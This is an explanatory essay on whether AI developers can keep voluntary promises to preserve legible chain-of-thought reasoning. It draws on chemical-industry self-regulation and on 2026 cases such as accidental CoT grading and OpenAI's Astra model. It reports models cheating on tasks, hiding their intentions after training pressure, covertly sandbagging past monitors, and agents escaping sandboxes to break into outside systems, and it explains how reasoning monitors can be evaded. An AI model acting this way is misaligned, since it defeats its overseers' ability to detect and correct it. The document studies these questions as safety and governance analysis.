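# When industry self-regulation holds up, and whether AI companies' promises of legible reasoning can last

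## What self-regulation is and what it means for an AI model's reasoning to be legible

In industry self-regulation, firms set rules for their own conduct beyond what the law requires. Chemical makers, nuclear plant operators, advertisers and video-game publishers have all tried it, often when the public distrusted them or they expected government to step in. AI developers have made promises of this kind since at least 2023. More recent promises cover the reasoning text that AI models write while they work on a problem. People and monitoring software can read this text, and it has helped researchers catch models misbehaving. But it takes time and computing power to produce, and engineers know of designs that would let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

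### Policies, pledges and programs

A self-regulatory program is a set of rules that firms in an industry adopt for themselves and that go beyond what the law requires. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) describes self-regulation as firms supplying a public good that no statute obliges them to supply. The OECD's *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015), a review of 23 consumer schemes, points out that firms may do everything themselves, from drafting the rules to enforcing them, or share the work with government.

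Who makes a promise matters, because a single firm that publishes its own policy can also rewrite it. AI examples are the scaling policies in which individual companies say what safeguards they will have in place as their models grow more capable. In a joint pledge, such as the commitments AI companies gave the White House in 2023, several firms sign the same text, often with no standing body to look after it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on the eight commitments and found especially weak performance on securing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and on third-party reporting.

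A program run by an association has more rules and procedures. A leading example is Responsible Care, which the Chemical Manufacturers Association launched in the United States in 1989. According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together included more than a hundred management practices, and submit a yearly assessment of its own progress, signed by the chief executive. The nearest counterpart in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers. The Forum takes a looser approach to legible reasoning. Its *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends norms to developers and allows other considerations to override them.

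Firms have selfish reasons to accept such rules. One is shared reputation, which means that outsiders judge all the firms in an industry by the conduct of any one of them. After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, other chemical companies' share prices fell too. According to industry polls that King and Lenox cite, only people living within a few miles of a plant told one chemical company from another. Another reason is regulatory threat, the prospect that government will impose rules if the industry does not restrain itself. In a National Academies chapter on environmental codes, Nash observes that trade associations began regulating their members only in industries that the public thought untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking in self-control.

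Firms with these motives are still tempted to let others do the work, a temptation that economists divide into three problems. Free riding means benefiting from others' restraint without showing any. A small chemical maker that stays out of Responsible Care still gains when the public comes to trust the industry. Adverse selection means that a program with weak entry rules tends to attract the firms that most need to hide poor performance. A heavy polluter joins because membership makes it look like cleaner firms. Moral hazard means cheating after joining. Responsible Care's pollution code named no level of reduction, so a member could meet it by using less paper in its offices.

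The free-rider problem applies to AI in much the same way. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry. The careless firm would bear only part of that loss, so each firm has an incentive to take less care than would be best for the industry. Adverse selection does not arise for a firm's private policy, because there is no group to join, but cheating still arises whenever outsiders cannot see what the firm is doing.

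The usual remedy for cheating is third-party verification, in which a body that the firm does not control checks the firm's compliance. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI models in use, places independent certification outside self-regulation proper. In its scheme, reputation, contracts and pressure from other firms hold a firm to a purely voluntary promise.

### How a chain of thought works

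A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers, each of which performs arithmetic on long lists of numbers. One trip through the stack is called a forward pass. Because the number of layers is fixed, a forward pass can perform only a limited number of calculation steps in sequence before it produces a token.

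Suppose a model has to multiply 4,817 by 6,253, and this takes more steps than one pass through its layers allows. The model can write down 4,817 × 6,000 = 28,902,000. The next passes take in that line with the rest of the text, so the model starts again from the first layer with a partial result. Three more partial products and a sum give 30,120,701. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares the process to jotting down working on a scratchpad. The text that a reasoning model writes to itself before it answers or acts is its chain of thought.

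Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer, in which information moves from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. Information can get from a high layer back to a low one only if the model writes a token and reads it back in. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) therefore conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through the text at some point. The limit applies only to steps that depend on one another, so a transformer can still do an enormous amount of arithmetic in parallel in a single pass, and none of it has to appear in the text.

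Legible reasoning is model reasoning carried out in text that a person or a monitoring program can read and follow. It depends on the architecture, which forces long reasoning into tokens, and on the model's habit of using words as people use them. Models acquire this habit because developers first train them to predict human writing, and it mostly survives later training. A model could in principle use ordinary words as a private code, so that its text carried information no one else could understand, but the habit makes this unlikely for now.

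Korbak and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, called this an opportunity that safety work should not waste. Part of their argument is that developers mostly train reasoning models by rewarding right answers, not by shaping the reasoning text, so there is less pressure on the text than on the answer to look acceptable. Models that cheat on a task have often written their intention beforehand, in phrases such as "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage". An automated monitor can read the chain of thought, flag such passages, and have the action blocked or sent to a person for review. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring the chain of thought can catch far more than monitoring actions and final outputs alone.

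Monitorability is the broader term for how well an observer can tell from a model's reasoning and actions whether it is misbehaving. Legible text helps, but it is an incomplete record. A model has to write out its reasoning to succeed at hard tasks, but on easier ones it only tends to. Korbak and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much of monitoring's success so far comes from the need to write and how much from the tendency. A short piece of harmful reasoning may fit inside a single pass through the model and never be written. Even on a long task, the reasoning the model writes out may be the harmless part. Korbak and colleagues think it likely that many of the gravest acts, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control, would take planning that has to be written out, though they leave the point open. An incriminating chain of thought is therefore much better evidence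 of misbehavior than a clean one is of safety.

### How legibility can be lost

The same paper calls the opportunity fragile, and most of the dangers it lists come from ordinary engineering decisions. The most direct danger is that a developer rewards or punishes the reasoning text itself during training, perhaps to make it shorter, tidier or free of offensive language. The model may then learn to write acceptable text while whatever drives its answers stays the same. Training the final answer to please people may also affect the reasoning indirectly, since the same internal processes produce both. Heavy training that rewards only right answers, not readability, may let the reasoning drift away from readable English.

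The harm from a given pressure has to be measured, and some of it looks milder than expected. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used three methods to train three small open models to reason more briefly. The models' written reasoning mostly became less faithful, meaning that it matched the real basis of the answer less well, but a monitor could still use it about as well as before. The result is encouraging, but the models had only four to eight billion parameters, so it is limited evidence about the leading commercial systems, which are far larger.

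A change of architecture can let a model reason without writing out its steps. Latent reasoning, informally called neuralese, takes place in a model's internal numbers instead of in text. In Meta's COCONUT design, for example, the model skips the word at the end of a pass and feeds its final list of numbers back in as the next input. Recurrent depth, which engineers also call a looped transformer, is a more modest change. It passes data through the same layers several times, so the model can compute more before writing a word. Reporting in September 2026 linked this design to OpenAI's Astra model.

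Some monitors may still work on latent designs. According to *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026), the loss in monitoring performance depends on the task and the monitor. Training a monitor on latent steps translated into words recovered the lost performance in mathematics but not in question answering. An observer using this method relies on a translation, which is worse than reading the reasoning itself.

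Legibility can also decline without any change in design or pressure on the text, because models get better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 benchmarks. With no chain of thought, the strongest model correctly answered half of the questions that take a person about three minutes. Three minutes is not long enough to plan much, but that span has doubled roughly every year.

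Part of the cause seems to be that the underlying models are improving. Developers judge a base model, which comes out of the first stage of training, partly by its perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), a team at OpenAI, found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models with lower perplexity tend to reason better without text, and that some architectural changes add to this ability. They expect models' chains of thought to become harder to monitor as developers scale the models up. The blogger draganover (2026) gathered further evidence for the link with perplexity in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*. A company could therefore keep all its promises about training and architecture and still see its models' reasoning become less visible.

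### Counting the steps between written tokens

Architecture, at least, can be measured by its opaque serial depth, the number of sequential steps a model can compute without writing anything readable. The simplest version counts layers per written token. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) gives the rules for other designs. For a looped model, the count is the depth of one loop times the number of loops. For latent reasoning, it is the depth of one pass times the number of latent steps. The counts below use round numbers chosen for illustration.

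| Design | Layers in sequence between readable tokens |
|---|---|
| 60 layers, one pass per token | 60 |
| 120 layers, one pass per token | 120 |
| 60 layers, looped twice per token | 120 |
| 60 layers, 1,000 latent steps before any word | 60,000 |

An ordinary 60-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning also goes through 60,000 layers in sequence, but it writes a token that people can read after every 60 layers. The table also shows why a loop is not alarming in itself, since a 60-layer block run twice is no deeper than a 120-layer stack run once. However, it is much easier to go from two loops to twenty than to build a stack ten times as tall.

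Layers make an awkward unit, because designers disagree about what counts as one. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, therefore broke the computation into elementary operations and measured the longest chain of them between two readable points. By hand they worked out upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models, from 4,490 operations for the smallest they examined to 11,662 for the largest. Sheffield and colleagues adjusted the definition and offer an approximation for a standard transformer:

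depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the length of the lists of numbers passed between them, S is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. For 60 layers, d = 8,192 and S = 131,072, the result is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 5,160. Doubling the number of layers doubles the result, while doubling the length of the text adds only 60. This is why years of building bigger transformers have raised the result slowly, and why a switch to latent reasoning could raise it very quickly.

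In Sheffield and colleagues' version of the measure, ordinary later training does not change the figure, even if it turns the model's text into gibberish. They accepted this so that a developer could work out a model's depth before training it. A low figure shows that a model must still write to reason at length, but not that the writing makes sense.

### The question

Keeping reasoning legible may impose a monitorability tax, which is the performance or money a developer gives up to keep its models monitorable. Hashim explains that recurrent depth is attractive because it gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members face this tradeoff, warns that commercial as well as technical pressures could end the period of readable reasoning.

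Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers build tests of monitorability, publish the results when they release a model, and weigh the scores when deciding what to train and deploy. They would accept a small loss of monitorability if training on the reasoning text made a model's aims much safer, and they warned that a rigid commitment to the text's present form might block such gains. Allowing such exceptions makes a promise of legible reasoning harder to design, because a developer trying to catch up with a rival could also use any exception meant for safety.

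A company that held back would bear the burden itself, while everyone with an interest in AI systems that people can check would benefit, including its competitors. Other industries have made promises under similar conditions, with mixed results. Can a promise to keep reasoning legible last when a company may gain an advantage by breaking it?

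## What AI companies have promised about legible reasoning and what they have done

Public statements about legible reasoning bind companies to different degrees. Employees have signed recommendations as individual researchers, which does not commit their employers to anything. A company's own rule about how it trains its models, such as the one OpenAI has, binds the company more because it is a commitment the company can break. In September 2026, OpenAI also said it would not let monitoring get worse beyond a limit, but it gave no figure for that limit.

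### Recommendations, rules and intentions

The 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues is still the recommendation with the widest support. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta co-wrote it, but nobody from xAI or the leading Chinese developers did. The co-authors signed as researchers, so a company that ignores the paper's advice on testing monitorability and publishing the results breaks no promise. That includes OpenAI, even though its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, helped write the paper.

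OpenAI's rule concerns training. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, a March 2025 paper by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at the company, tested whether one model could catch another cheating on programming tasks by reading its chain of thought. The paper reports that this worked even when the monitor was the weaker model, but that punishing a model for the bad intentions it writes down can teach it to stop writing them down while it goes on cheating. The remedy is to reward the outcome and leave the reasoning alone.

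In *An Alien Mind*, an essay on OpenAI's website, Pachocki (2026) writes that the company has "strived to maintain the rule of not supervising the reasoning process". He traces the rule to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. OpenAI hid that model's chain of thought from users, mainly to avoid later pressure to train it into something presentable, and partly to stop competitors from training their own models on it. Hiding the chain of thought may well protect it, but it also leaves most outsiders unable to check whether OpenAI is keeping the rule. The rule also covers only one of the ways legibility can disappear, because it places no limit on a model's architecture or on how much the model can work out without writing.

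Anthropic's position has been less firm. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT means chain of thought), by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, reports that when Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4, it had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid training on the reasoning text. Later it did want to avoid this, but it relied little on readable reasoning to argue in its risk reports that its models were safe. Redwood concludes that preserving readable reasoning was not a top priority at Anthropic.

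Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework lists automated monitoring of a model's explicit reasoning as an early safeguard against deceptive models. This plan to monitor the text does not commit the company to keeping it readable. A Meta employee signed the position paper, while other Meta researchers developed COCONUT, a design for reasoning without words. The Chinese developer DeepSeek made reasoning easier for people to follow in its R1 model, released in January 2025. During training, it rewarded the model for keeping its reasoning in one language and accepted a slight loss of performance. OpenAI's rule forbids rewarding the reasoning text in this way.

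AI companies had no joint pledge on architecture in force when the dispute over Astra broke out in September 2026, and some OpenAI staff were asking for one. Tomek Korbak, the position paper's first author and by then an OpenAI employee, wrote that he would love the leading developers to commit jointly never to train a large recurrent model that people could not monitor. His colleague Micah Carroll called for shared bounds on monitorability. Joshua Achiam, also at OpenAI, opposed making legibility a principle because he thought it was too fragile to build a safety strategy on.

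### Training on the reasoning by accident

A rule against training on the reasoning text can fail because of a software error. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The grader is often another language model that reads a transcript of the attempt. If an engineer forgets to remove the reasoning text from that transcript, the grader may reward or punish the model for its reasoning.

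Anthropic has more than once accidentally exposed a model's chain of thought to the system that set the reward during training. One error affected about 8 percent of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error had already gone unnoticed in the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate, earlier error exposed less than 0.01 percent of samples in Opus 4.6's training, mostly near the end. Anthropic disclosed both errors in its published safety documents.

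Redwood Research praised the disclosure but thought the larger error was easy to prevent. It estimated that someone could have noticed the problem in a few hours, and that one person could have built a reasonably reliable system for catching such faults in a couple of weeks. One suggestion was to inspect 100 random examples of what the grader receives. If 8 percent of episodes are faulty, the sample will miss all of them only about once in 4,000 tries. If 0.01 percent are faulty, it will miss them 99 times out of 100, so the smaller error called for an automatic check. Redwood guessed that neither accident was the main reason Claude models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do. It suspected that Claude does not separate its reasoning sharply from its answers, so training on the answers shapes both.

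The same article praised OpenAI for seemingly keeping its own models' reasoning free of such pressure. But OpenAI then discovered that graders had seen the chain of thought during part of the reinforcement learning of several recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. It found this by checking past training with a system it had built to detect automatically when a grader can see the chain of thought. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the faulty grader had scored 1.5 percent of the episodes.

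OpenAI published an investigation and concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have done substantial harm, mainly because graders gave much the same scores whether or not they could see the reasoning, and because the models' results on the monitorability tests that OpenAI introduced in December 2025 stayed fairly constant through the affected stages. The company also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the test results unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

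Before publication, OpenAI sent a draft to Redwood Research, which responded with *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The review mostly agrees with OpenAI and estimates that the evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra worry the news had caused. OpenAI's tests had ruled out a large and obvious effect. The company had also run further experiments, all but one of which put more samples under pressure than the accident had, and did not see the changes it was looking for.

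Those tests could still have missed very small or specific effects. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking had written that it wanted power in one in a thousand of the episodes the faulty grader scored, and the grader marked down only those episodes. They would make up about 15 in every million training episodes. The model could have learned to stop mentioning such aims without any change in its general monitorability score. Whether such weak pressure matters depends on the amount of training, which OpenAI treats as a commercial secret. The reviewer assumed a run of ten trillion tokens. OpenAI could not rule out from its measurements that the reasoning had swayed the grader in 1 percent of the affected episodes, which in a run of that size would contain as many as 1.5 billion tokens.

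The reviewer put the chance that the models had learned to suppress signs of dangerous aims at perhaps 3 percent. If they had, OpenAI would have lost early evidence about a model's aims, but the model would probably still have to write out its planning for a complicated harmful act, and a monitor could catch it. The reviewer also notes that the case would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of choosing its evidence to look good, because parts of it rest on facts the company did not share.

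OpenAI had therefore broken its rule without knowing it, while well-informed outsiders were pointing to it as the company that kept the rule. No one could have enforced the promise then, because no one knew of the breach. The public learned of it only because OpenAI built a detector and chose to publish what it found. Both companies' openness counts in their favor, but the public record contains only the failures that companies have looked for and reported.

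### The dispute over Astra

On September 1, 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built its new model, Astra, with recurrent depth, citing an anonymous person with knowledge of the model's development. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Researchers at Redwood had recently helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Greenblatt explained that the researchers had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought to work out what had happened. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Many researchers recognized such a line, but no company had signed an agreement to respect it.

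Pachocki replied within hours that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He did not deny that Astra used recurrence. Hashim explains that GPT-4 could do little in a single step, so a model at most twice as deep must still write down much of its reasoning. Full latent reasoning would allow thousands of unwritten steps, far more than doubling GPT-4's depth would.

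If the figure is accurate, Astra does not reason in neuralese, and some of the most alarmed critics accepted the figure. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called the clarification great news. Others worried more about later models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was not too concerned about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but saw a serious risk that developers would gradually move to large numbers of loops. OpenAI has never published the number of layers in GPT-4, so outsiders could not convert Pachocki's ratio into a number of layers. When Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it back to Pachocki's post.

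OpenAI released Astra on September 3. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's account of the model's tests and safeguards, reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Earlier that year, in a study of whether models can control their own reasoning text, OpenAI had described models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor.

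In the standard tests, a second model, the monitor, receives some record of Astra's work on a task and answers a question about it. Researchers might slip a hint into a medical question and ask the monitor whether the hint changed Astra's answer. In other tests, the monitor has to identify the steps Astra took to solve a problem, or say whether it cheated. The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears, so a monitor that catches 80 percent and clears 90 percent scores 72 percent.

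A monitor that could read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning, though the gap narrowed where Astra wrote more. Most of the drop came from Astra writing brief reasoning, sometimes almost none, that left out the evidence a monitor needs. A monitor that could see both the reasoning and the actions also did worse on Astra at most lengths. A monitor that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, but OpenAI attributes part of that gain to flaws in the tests rather than to a more transparent model.

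OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also measured abilities that would help a model avoid monitoring if it tried to.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed instructions about what its reasoning should look like (OpenAI, 750 to 1,250 tokens of reasoning) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Obeyed such instructions (UK institute) | 48% | 93% |
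| Human working time of math problems it solved half the time with no chain of thought (UK institute) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Share of deliberate wrong answers that a monitor of the reasoning caught, after researchers told the model to underperform and hide it (OpenAI) | nearly 100% | under 11% |

The last row describes what Astra can do on request, and OpenAI stresses that most of its worrying results came from tests of this kind. Still, OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". This matters for every other safety test, because a model that can fail on purpose without being caught can appear less dangerous than it is. The UK institute was more cautious about its own results. It had little time, could not finish its tests of Astra working as an agent, and warned that Astra might have seen some of the math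 problems in training. It made no claim about how well the model could be monitored overall.

Other findings were more reassuring. When a secret side task was hard enough to require written reasoning, a monitor with access to everything always noticed it. OpenAI infers that the danger is mainly misconduct a model can carry out without written reasoning. That does limit the danger, but the UK institute's math result suggests that a single release greatly expanded what a model can do without writing its reasoning down.

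OpenAI released the model because other tests showed it to be better behaved. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol. But some of the evidence of good behavior came from reading Astra's chain of thought, and a model that writes down less will also reveal fewer faults. OpenAI amended the card on September 9, stating that an absence of observed failures did not establish reliability and that readers should weigh it alongside the limits of monitoring. The company also began monitoring all of Astra's tool use for outside customers, which it said took significant computing power.

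Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper asking developers to report this kind of result. Under an EU code of practice, developers now report such results to regulators. OpenAI did fairly well by the standards of the 2025 paper. It tested monitorability, published results that embarrassed it, and explained why it released the model anyway. The release did not go against the paper, which had set no minimum score for release.

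### A limit without a number

OpenAI also made its strongest statement on the subject in the system card, writing that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behavior carries over to unfamiliar situations. It promised to explain its approach in the coming months. The card does not specify the limit, the test that would measure it or who would decide that a model had crossed it. The limit also does not protect legible reasoning in particular. OpenAI wrote that monitoring could instead rely on a model's internal activity, on training models to confess, or on a combination of methods. It could therefore let the chain of thought become unreadable and still keep its promise, provided that another method worked.

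OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary published on the same day, goes a little further on the chain of thought itself and calls preserving its monitorability "a core goal of the research program". OpenAI can still release a model that falls short of a research goal. It published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for its next release, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on November 17, less than eleven weeks after it had declared the limit.

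### Why monitorability fell

OpenAI's explanation is that Astra is more capable. Korbak attributed the fall to a jump in intelligence, not to pressure on the reasoning text or changes in architecture. OpenAI is more careful in the system card, where it is "fairly confident" that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought and "quite confident" that architecture does not account for Astra's greater control over what it writes. The second statement does not cover the other ability that changed, Astra's capacity to solve problems without writing, which one would expect recurrent depth to help. In November Pachocki and colleagues found that some architectural changes do improve that ability.

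The size of the change is another reason for doubt. In December 2025, Greenblatt found that the length of math problems models could solve without a chain of thought was doubling about every nine months. At that rate, the more than eightfold rise in the UK institute's figures from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra would take a little over two years. The two sets of tests differ, and if Astra had seen some of the problems before, part of the increase isn't real. But a steady rise in general capability would not obviously produce an increase that large, and critics have reasonably asked what else changed.

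Training may be part of the answer, since Astra, unlike earlier models, gained control over its chain of thought as reinforcement learning went on. Pachocki describes how this could happen without anyone breaking OpenAI's rule. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems and with calls to software tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of those exchanges, which blurs the boundary between them and the reasoning it leaves unsupervised. Redwood had raised the same possibility in its review of the accidental grading. It added that developers train new models partly on text from older ones, so a fault in one model's reasoning can pass to the next. Redwood thought either route could matter more than the small amount of accidental grading, and warned activists and company staff against focusing too much on that one error.

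The cause of the fall affects what a company could sensibly promise. If looping caused it, a company could promise to limit its loops. If training on neighboring text caused it, a company would need a stricter rule about what it supervises, and might have to give up some usefulness to follow it. If the main cause is general capability, neither promise would be enough, and keeping reasoning legible would eventually require limiting how capable the models are. Outsiders cannot determine the cause, because that would require training comparable models with and without each change, and only OpenAI can do that for Astra. On the published evidence, greater capability explains much of the fall. The case that architecture contributed nothing is weaker, since it rests on OpenAI's word and on a statement about only one of the two abilities.

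### How companies have kept other promises

The companies' record on earlier voluntary promises is mixed. In the 2025 study of the White House commitments, OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, while the average for the sixteen companies was only a little over half. The researchers scored what each company had disclosed publicly, so a low score may reflect silence as well as inaction. Silence is reasonable for security commitments, since a company has good reasons not to describe its defenses in detail, but it breaks a commitment to report. Legible reasoning raises a similar problem to security, because a company can say that describing its architecture or the scale of its training would help competitors. OpenAI did not disclose Astra's depth or the size of the training run in which it had mistakenly graded reasoning.

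Anthropic's promise to pause is a closer parallel, because keeping it could have made the company fall behind its competitors. In its first scaling policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued. Anthropic made the change publicly and broke no rule, because it was free to amend its own policy.

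OpenAI now makes a looser promise of the same kind. Pachocki writes that the company will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", and that no developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards, and he wants governments or outside auditors to make them compulsory. Anthropic's reason for giving up its promise to pause could equally justify giving up legible reasoning, because a developer that rejects a more efficient design on its own may only let one that adopts it take the lead.

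## Four views on whether promises of legible reasoning can last

People who want AI models to keep reasoning in readable text disagree about whether a company's promise could ensure that they do. Some think the leading developers have enough incentive of their own to keep such a promise. A second group wants the promise backed by law, and a third wants much more evidence before anyone relies on it. A fourth expects readable reasoning to fade whatever companies promise, and would rather have them commit to effective oversight by any method. The views overlap. Micah Carroll of OpenAI, for example, thinks developers share an interest in common limits but doubts that all of them will hold back voluntarily.

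### A common interest among a few firms

The hopeful view starts from a developer's own need to know what its models are doing. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped the closed environments meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face. In its report on the breach, quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), OpenAI states that its current system for monitoring chains of thought "would have caught the initial relevant activity" and alerted the security team more than a day earlier. The system was not running at the time. The agents also got into OpenAI's own computers, so a developer that lets its monitoring decay may be the first one harmed.

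Each developer also has a stake in how its rivals behave. Few companies train frontier models, and agents from several of them broke into outside systems in 2026. Carroll called the danger "an industry-wide issue" and warned that without shared safety requirements, the only question was which company would cause the next incident.

If developers value legible reasoning this much, the main threat to it is a belief that rivals have already abandoned it. When Pachocki answered the reports about Astra, he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". His worry makes sense only if other developers would hold back as long as they thought OpenAI was holding back too. A joint promise would then work mainly by reassuring developers that their rivals were holding back, and it could succeed without any penalty for breaking it.

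Several people asked for such a promise in September. Mowshowitz (2026) collected their statements in *Astra is hard to monitor*. Jasmine Wang, a co-author of the 2025 position paper, called for "a multilab commitment/standard to avoid neuralese". Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project urged Pachocki to organize an industry-wide standard, and added that it would need careful technical specifications as well as political will.

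The Frontier Model Forum already recommends in writing that developers, "all else equal", prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, until other methods offer similar insight into a model. Its example is a developer that rejects a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. Most developers could accept that trade. The Forum gives no example of a change that would make a model much more capable but its reasoning slightly less legible, the trade that would tempt a company most.

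Restraint has been profitable in other industries. Andrew King, who co-wrote the Responsible Care study, describes one case in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an essay for Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business. Fishermen at Port Lincoln in Australia reduced their own catch limits for tuna and lobster, and had higher profits, lower costs and a healthier fishery as a result. A fisherman who leaves lobsters in the sea gets some of the benefit back in later catches, much as a developer benefits from being able to read its own agents' reasoning. But AI developers also compete for customers, and can lose them to a rival with a cheaper or more capable model.

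Mowshowitz accepts most of this argument but doubts its conclusion. He calls a monitorable chain of thought both a private good and a public good, and expects companies to give up too much of it because they consider only the private benefit. If more looping makes models better, he writes, a low number of loops is "unlikely to be a stable equilibrium", so he wants an explicit agreement.

### Law behind the promise

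King is sympathetic to self-regulation in his essay, but he puts penalties first among the conditions for success. A program needs "a direct sanctioning mechanism" for firms that break its rules, then impartial checks and a forum for revising the rules. Otherwise, a firm can take credit for belonging while changing nothing. King reports that Responsible Care members performed worse than other chemical firms when the program had no effective inspections or penalties, and that his later research suggested an improvement once it had both.

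King points out that an industry association that punishes its members may violate antitrust law, which is why effective programs tend to rely on outside groups or the threat of government regulation for enforcement. AI companies have the same difficulty, since rivals that jointly renounce an efficient design may appear to be restricting competition. Mowshowitz suggests that they could make matching commitments that are "technically not an agreement for legal reasons". That might avoid the antitrust problem, but nobody would be entitled to punish a company that broke its commitment.

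The legal researchers Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter argue in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability, and that progress in capability "cannot come at the expense of AI scrutability". They start from that year's incidents, including an attack by OpenAI agents on the software service RubyGems in May that independent researchers discovered only months later. Investigators relied heavily on written reasoning after the Hugging Face breach. A company that abandons written reasoning also removes evidence that others could use against it, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to the company alone.

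Some support for legislation comes from inside the industry. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had joined OpenAI, compared the quarrel over Astra to investors arguing online about companies' finances without audited accounts. He wants legislation that gives independent experts access to developers' architectural decisions and lets them report candidly to the government and the public. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, agreed and added that such experts would need deep access and perhaps a lot of computing power. In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces in *An alien mind: Jakub Pachocki warns us*, Carroll welcomed voluntary slowdowns but said "it's hard to rely on all actors to do them as necessary".

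Ball and Pachocki want different laws. Ball asks for scrutiny, which could let a company build an unmonitorable model as long as everyone knew about it. Pachocki wants mandatory safety requirements that could stop development. The EU's code of practice is closer to Ball's position. Constantin explains that companies that sign it must send regulators five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant test of a model. Regulators can use these samples to check a company's account of its tests, but can learn little from them about reasoning that a model never wrote down.

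One objection to waiting for law is that legislation is slow. Mowshowitz thinks government action is the best solution, but doubts that governments yet have the institutions to carry it out, and concludes that some voluntary action has to come first.

### Evidence before promises

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the evaluator METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, thinks that talk of auditing promises puts "the cart before the horse" because there is not yet enough to audit. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove. There is also no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. OpenAI's limit, for example, has no number, so no auditor could check whether the company had respected it.

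Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce far more evidence and to publish as much of it as they can. Publication would help companies share technical details with competitors, which is socially and legally hard to do in private. Their researchers already study rivals' published safety documents for ideas about monitoring, but the documents seldom contain enough detail to copy. Publication would also bring in scientists who do not work for AI companies and have much less to gain from moving fast, and it would let outsiders judge evaluators by how they reached their conclusions. METR's own report fell somewhat short of this ideal because it described its methods at length but did not include its prompts or code.

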